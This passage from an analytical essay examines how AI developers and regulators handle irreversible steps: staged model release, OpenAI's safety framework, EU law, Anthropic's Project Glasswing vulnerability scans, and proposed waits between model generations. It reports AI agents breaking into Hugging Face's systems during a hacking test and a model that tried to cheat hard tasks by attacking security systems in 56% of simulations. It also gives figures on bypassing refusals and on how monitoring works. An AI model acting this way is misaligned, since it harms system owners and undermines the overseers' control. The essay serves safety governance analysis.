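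The possibility of extinction also weakens the argument for publishing a model because a rival probably will. Suppose a published model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth a loss of 100,000, and the other benefits are as before. Hosting first is then better unless a rival is more than 95% likely to publish. If the loss is a million, that threshold rises to 99.5%. When the possible loss is that large, even a small chance that rivals will also hold back is worth preserving.

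Waiting could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. Bostrom worries that a short pause might become a permanent ban, so that people never gain the benefits of superintelligence. Such a ban would be an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's future prospects depended on superintelligence. Tan calls the costs of delay "recoverable and finite". That is wrong for the people who die in the meantime, but closer to the truth for humanity as a whole, because people living under a ban could still repeal it unless its enforcers had made that impossible.

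## Deployment rules that treat irreversible steps differently

Developers seldom publish a model's weights as soon as they finish it. Most give more people access in stages, and each stage leaves them less able to withdraw the model. A rule for each stage has to account for how much harm the model might do before it is withdrawn and how likely the withdrawal is to fail.

In the model example, suppose the developer publishes the weights at once and tries to recall them if the tests go badly, but the recall fails with probability η. Publishing is then worth 15.5 − 3.5η, compared with 14.5 for hosting first, so the developer should publish if η is below about 29%. If the chance of harm were 20% instead of 10%, publishing would be worth 11 − 7η, compared with 14 for hosting first. Hosting first would then be better even if the recall were certain to work, because publishing would cause too much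 expected harm in period one. A developer can therefore take a reversible step on weaker evidence than an irreversible step requires, but it still needs some evidence.

### Six steps from the laboratory to a handover

The table orders the common steps by how much they foreclose. The last column is a proposal, not an existing standard.

| Step | What nobody can take back | What the developer can learn | Evidence to require before the next step |
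|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Damage to outsiders; flaws passed on to later models | Whether the model respects limits when it has tools | Staff have stopped the model in drills, and testers have measured its dangerous abilities with refusals removed |
| Selected partners | Whatever partners have seen or leaked | What skilled people can do with the model | Outside experts have attacked the safeguards, and the developer knows how often they succeed |
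| Hosted access with monitoring, for verified users | Attacks and bad advice already carried out | What misuse looks like and what the monitors miss | Monitors catch planted misuse, and a rehearsed withdrawal takes a day or less |
| Hosted access for everyone | The same harms across more people | Harms too rare to appear in a trial | Testers have retrained the model as a criminal would, and defenders have had time to repair what it can attack |
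| Published weights | The model itself | How strangers use copies that nobody monitors | Before any handover, staff have taken the work back and done it without AI |
| Authority that nobody can revoke | The power to correct later mistakes | Little that anyone could still use | No further step |

Internal use is the easiest step to reverse, but it can still harm outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a hacking test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI now expects staff to pause work if its monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about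 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI also used the incident to build a test that gave models very hard tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of simulations, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed this particular failure, but weaker evidence about failures that nobody has thought to test for.

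A developer can choose partners carefully and still lose control of who can use its model. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic was investigating how a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside supplier. Anthropic could end that access unless someone had copied the weights.

One model can be at two stages of release at once. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached Critical, the company's highest danger level for hacking. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). But it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. This seems better than a single rule for the whole model, since most users don't need the most dangerous abilities.

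In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI has further layers of defence and can improve them while it hosts the model. If it had published the weights, anyone who wanted to remove the remaining refusals could have started from a model that already let those requests through.

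A government could hand over authority to an AI without the model's weights being published, for example by letting a hosted model run its tax offices. The most useful evidence of whether it could take the work back would be a drill in which staff do the work without AI for a month. If they can't, the government has already lost some of its ability to reverse the handover, even if it can still cancel the contract.

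### OpenAI's test of "irremediable" harm

OpenAI rated Astra under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which focuses most on dangers that meet five criteria. They must be plausible, measurable, new with advanced AI, and severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The fifth criterion is "Instantaneous or irremediable", meaning the severe harms must be "immediately felt" or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". OpenAI based the list partly on a framework from Meta, which applies almost the same test to catastrophic outcomes.

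The word "or" means that a harm can qualify without being irreversible. An attack that stopped bank payments for a week and cost $300 billion would count as immediate even if the banks recovered fully. A slow harm counts only if it has no feasible remedy, but OpenAI doesn't define "feasible", so it is unclear who must be able to repair the harm, by when or at what cost. Gradual loss of control could go years without meeting this criterion, because a remedy would remain feasible until quite late. OpenAI does track the risk of AI speeding up its own improvement, which it calls "potentially irremediable".

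The criterion determines only which dangers OpenAI tracks. A separate rule covers some of the steps it may take, including publishing a model's weights. If OpenAI publishes the weights, it must reassess the model whenever the earlier assessment no longer fits, and its testers should retrain the model before release, as an attacker would. The rule accounts for publication changing the danger, but it doesn't require stronger evidence on the grounds that publication can't be reversed.

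For Critical models, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of the work on Astra while it only suspected the model was Critical, and declared its safeguards sufficient on the day it confirmed the rating. The public record therefore doesn't show a full halt.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible because they require evidence of what a rival has done rather than a prediction. But if every developer followed the rule, each release with weak safeguards could justify other developers weakening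 theirs slightly.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped the company's safeguards by stage, covering research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet legal requirements, includes a category called loss of control, which covers the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording describes an irreversible step better than "irremediable" does, because it specifies the power people would lose.

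### Ease of reversal in European law

Article 7 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses of AI to the list of high-risk systems, which must meet stricter requirements. The Commission must consider, among other factors, whether an outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it. Under the same provision, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

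This exclusion is simple to apply but crude. Suppose a screening program rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, and the employer notices within a day and interviews her. The law would still treat the outcome as not easily reversible, although the employer has repaired much of the harm. If an agent deletes a company's records, the Commission has to judge how easily someone could restore them, with no standard for how much time or money that may take.

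Article 7 also concerns how people use AI, such as for hiring or lending, rather than whether a developer can withdraw a model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to addressing reversibility. It lists difficulty of reversal among the features that can make a risk systemic, and describes changes that would take "extraordinary" effort or resources to remedy, though that word leaves much to judgement.

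### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a developer delaying a release to give defenders time. In April it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The table shows what happened to the serious flaws from that scan.

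| Stage reached by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Model estimated the flaw was high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| It was real | 1,587 |
| It was real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had repaired it | 75 |

The 530 include some reports that maintainers asked to receive unchecked. Flaws had become easy to find, so the bottleneck was checking and repairing them. Repairing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

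On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing and predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*). Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months later. The forecast was about many companies, but attackers need only one such model, so it overstated how long defenders had.

Repairs did not keep up with reports. In September, VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 flaws marked fixed and 2,096 more reported to maintainers in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covered the November count of 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported. Between the two counts, reports more than doubled while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*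 (2026) also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

The security expert Bruce Schneier complained earlier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain.

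These counts probably understate the repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports 629 confirmed repairs, almost three times the ledger's figure four weeks earlier. Even so, maintainers had confirmed repairs for only about one in eight of the 5,087 reported open-source flaws.

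### What the head start was worth

A delay helps defenders only if they can fix flaws before attackers get an equivalent model. Suppose fixes take *R* months from the day defenders first get the model, and attackers get an equivalent one *L* months after defenders do. Attackers can then exploit unfixed flaws for *R* − *L* months, or not at all if *L* is larger.

With a five-month head start, an owner who needs six months to repair everything is exposed for one month instead of six, and an owner who needs 24 months is exposed for 19. The head start removes about 83% of the first owner's exposure but only about 21% of the second's.

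Mozilla resembles the first owner. By late May it had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using one of Anthropic's public models on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteer maintainers are more like the second owner. If they made 629 repairs in about eight months and continued at that pace, they would need more than five years in total to repair all 5,087 reported flaws, and a five-month lead would remove only about 8% of the exposure. These figures are rough, because attackers would not find every flaw and maintainers usually fix the worst first.

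The small number of recorded repairs therefore doesn't show that the delay was worthless. Companies with their own engineers probably gained a lot from it, while many volunteer projects gained little. By this calculation, cutting a month from repair time helps as much as delaying attackers by a month. Faster repair also doesn't depend on what rivals do, and it doesn't keep a useful model from anyone. Paying maintainers and helping them check reports would probably have been a better use of extra money than a longer delay.

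Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had checked only about 6,000, so it began offering regular scans to projects that want them. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work of checking to maintainers.

Anthropic also plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws, instead of the customary 90 days, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline gives owners a reason to hurry, but it also gives attackers the details sooner. The average repair takes two weeks, but many will take longer than 30 days. A project with one volunteer may need an exception.

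### Piloting early and committing late

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, modelled a firm that can install an AI system now, run a limited pilot, or wait. Installation costs money that the firm can't recover, and AI is improving quickly. Leaving out discounting and a scale factor, the three choices are worth

Install now = *km*₀ − *I* + (*k* + *d*)[*m*₀ + ρ(E[*M*] − *m*₀)]

Wait = E[max{*kM* − *I*, 0}]

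Pilot = −*p* + E[max{(*k* + ℓ)*M* − *I*, 0}]

- *k* is the firm's own skill at using AI.
- *m*₀ is how capable AI is today, and *M* is how capable it will be later, which nobody yet knows.
- *I* is the cost of installation and *p* is the cost of a pilot.
- *d* is the skill the firm gains from full use, and ℓ is the skill it gains from a pilot.
- ρ (rho) is the share of later improvements that an installed system can take in without a second installation.

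This example sets *k* = 1, *m*₀ = 6, *I* = 10 and *p* = 1. An installed system captures a quarter of later improvements, a pilot raises the firm's skill by a quarter, and the firm learns nothing extra from full use. In the first column, *M* is equally likely to be 8 or 16. The second column assumes faster progress.

| Choice | *M* is 8 or 16 | *M* is 12 or 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Install now | 3.5 | 4.5 |
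| Wait | 3 | 6 |
| Pilot | 4 | 9 |

Faster progress makes every choice more valuable, but installing now falls from second place to last because it would tie the firm to a system that misses most of the improvement. Tewari calls this the AI waiting paradox. In the first column, the pilot beats waiting because it costs 1 and builds skill worth 2, but it would be worse than waiting if it taught the firm nothing. Installing now becomes the best choice if ρ is above one third in the first column or 70% in the second.

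The model concerns a firm's own money. Tewari, who works at a venture investor, left out competition and harm to other people. A firm in his model can lose at most *p* on a pilot, but a pilot of a dangerous system could do far more harm to others. The lesson applies to public decisions only when people can end the pilot before it does much damage.

In the model example, hosting first is worth 11 + 3.5*s*, where *s* is the share of harmful models that the tests catch. A closed trial that raised *s* from 50% to 80% would add 1.05, so a developer should run it if its expenses and any harm it causes total less than that. Publishing weights can't be undone, even as a pilot, but contracted testers can work with a copy under supervision.

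### A wait before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that laboratories that build a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to help build the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause.

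Deleting a model may not undo the effects of using it inside the laboratory. If the model has hidden flaws and helps to train its successor, the successor may inherit them and would still have them after the first model is deleted. The longer a laboratory uses models this way, the more of its code and research it would have to check again.

Whether 60 to 90 days is long enough depends on what researchers do with the time. A laboratory can also improve safety without delaying any model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) describes a laboratory that moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In his main scenario, this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

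Customers lose less from slower research if a laboratory would use most of its computing power for other purposes even after rapid development ends. Gan reports that one leading laboratory spends at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. If that continued, customers would lose less from slowing research than from the alternative, which favours Amodei's approach.

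A repeated wait could also use up a developer's lead. If a laboratory were six months ahead and lost three months with each generation, a rival that didn't wait would catch up after two generations. If it lost two months each time, the rival would need three generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because staff could keep working with the older model, and rivals that copy the leader would slow down too. A law that covered every American laboratory would remove the problem between those laboratories but not with foreign rivals.

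David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Established companies can afford assessments and resident evaluators more easily than new ones, so the objection has some merit for those parts of the plan. It is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply mainly to laboratories, including Anthropic, that have just built a much stronger model. A better objection is that the waiting period lasts a fixed number of days regardless of what the tests find. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 had the same weakness. Amodei's proposed power to block training could correct it if the law stated in advance which results would extend the wait.

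### How much delay each case warrants

A reasonable minimum delay before publishing a model's weights is the time needed for testing and repair. CAISI and Anthropic both assessed GLM-5.3 within about a month of its release, and a serious flaw takes about two weeks to repair, so two months would cover testing and the first repairs. After about six months, an equally capable open model will probably exist, and further delay will mostly deprive law-abiding users of access.

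The other cases have no single natural delay, and for entrenched control an adaptive speed limit makes more sense than a fixed date. The delays in the table are judgements, and a better estimate of any of these dangers could change them considerably.

| Case | What closes | What people could learn first | Who must act | Delay that seems warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | The power to withdraw the model | What a retrained copy can attack, and how soon rivals will match it | The developer, then the owners of vulnerable software | Two to six months for a model clearly more dangerous than any already public; none for a weaker one |
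| Hazardous knowledge | Secrecy | Whether a defence is possible and how long it will take | Whoever holds the finding, and whoever can build the defence | One to three months for most software flaws; years for ways to make a pandemic virus; none for replacing weak encryption |
| Deaths, including extinction | The lives, and after extinction all later choices | Rates of harm in small trials; for extinction, results from weaker systems | Providers and investigators; for extinction, governments together | The length of a staged trial for ordinary risks; for extinction, as long as each year of delay lowers the chance by more than about 0.8 percentage points, counting only people now alive |
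| Control that entrenches itself | The public's power to correct mistakes | Whether staff can take the work back and do it without AI | Legislatures and courts, while they are still independent | None for a trial that people can end; no fixed limit for a handover that they can't |
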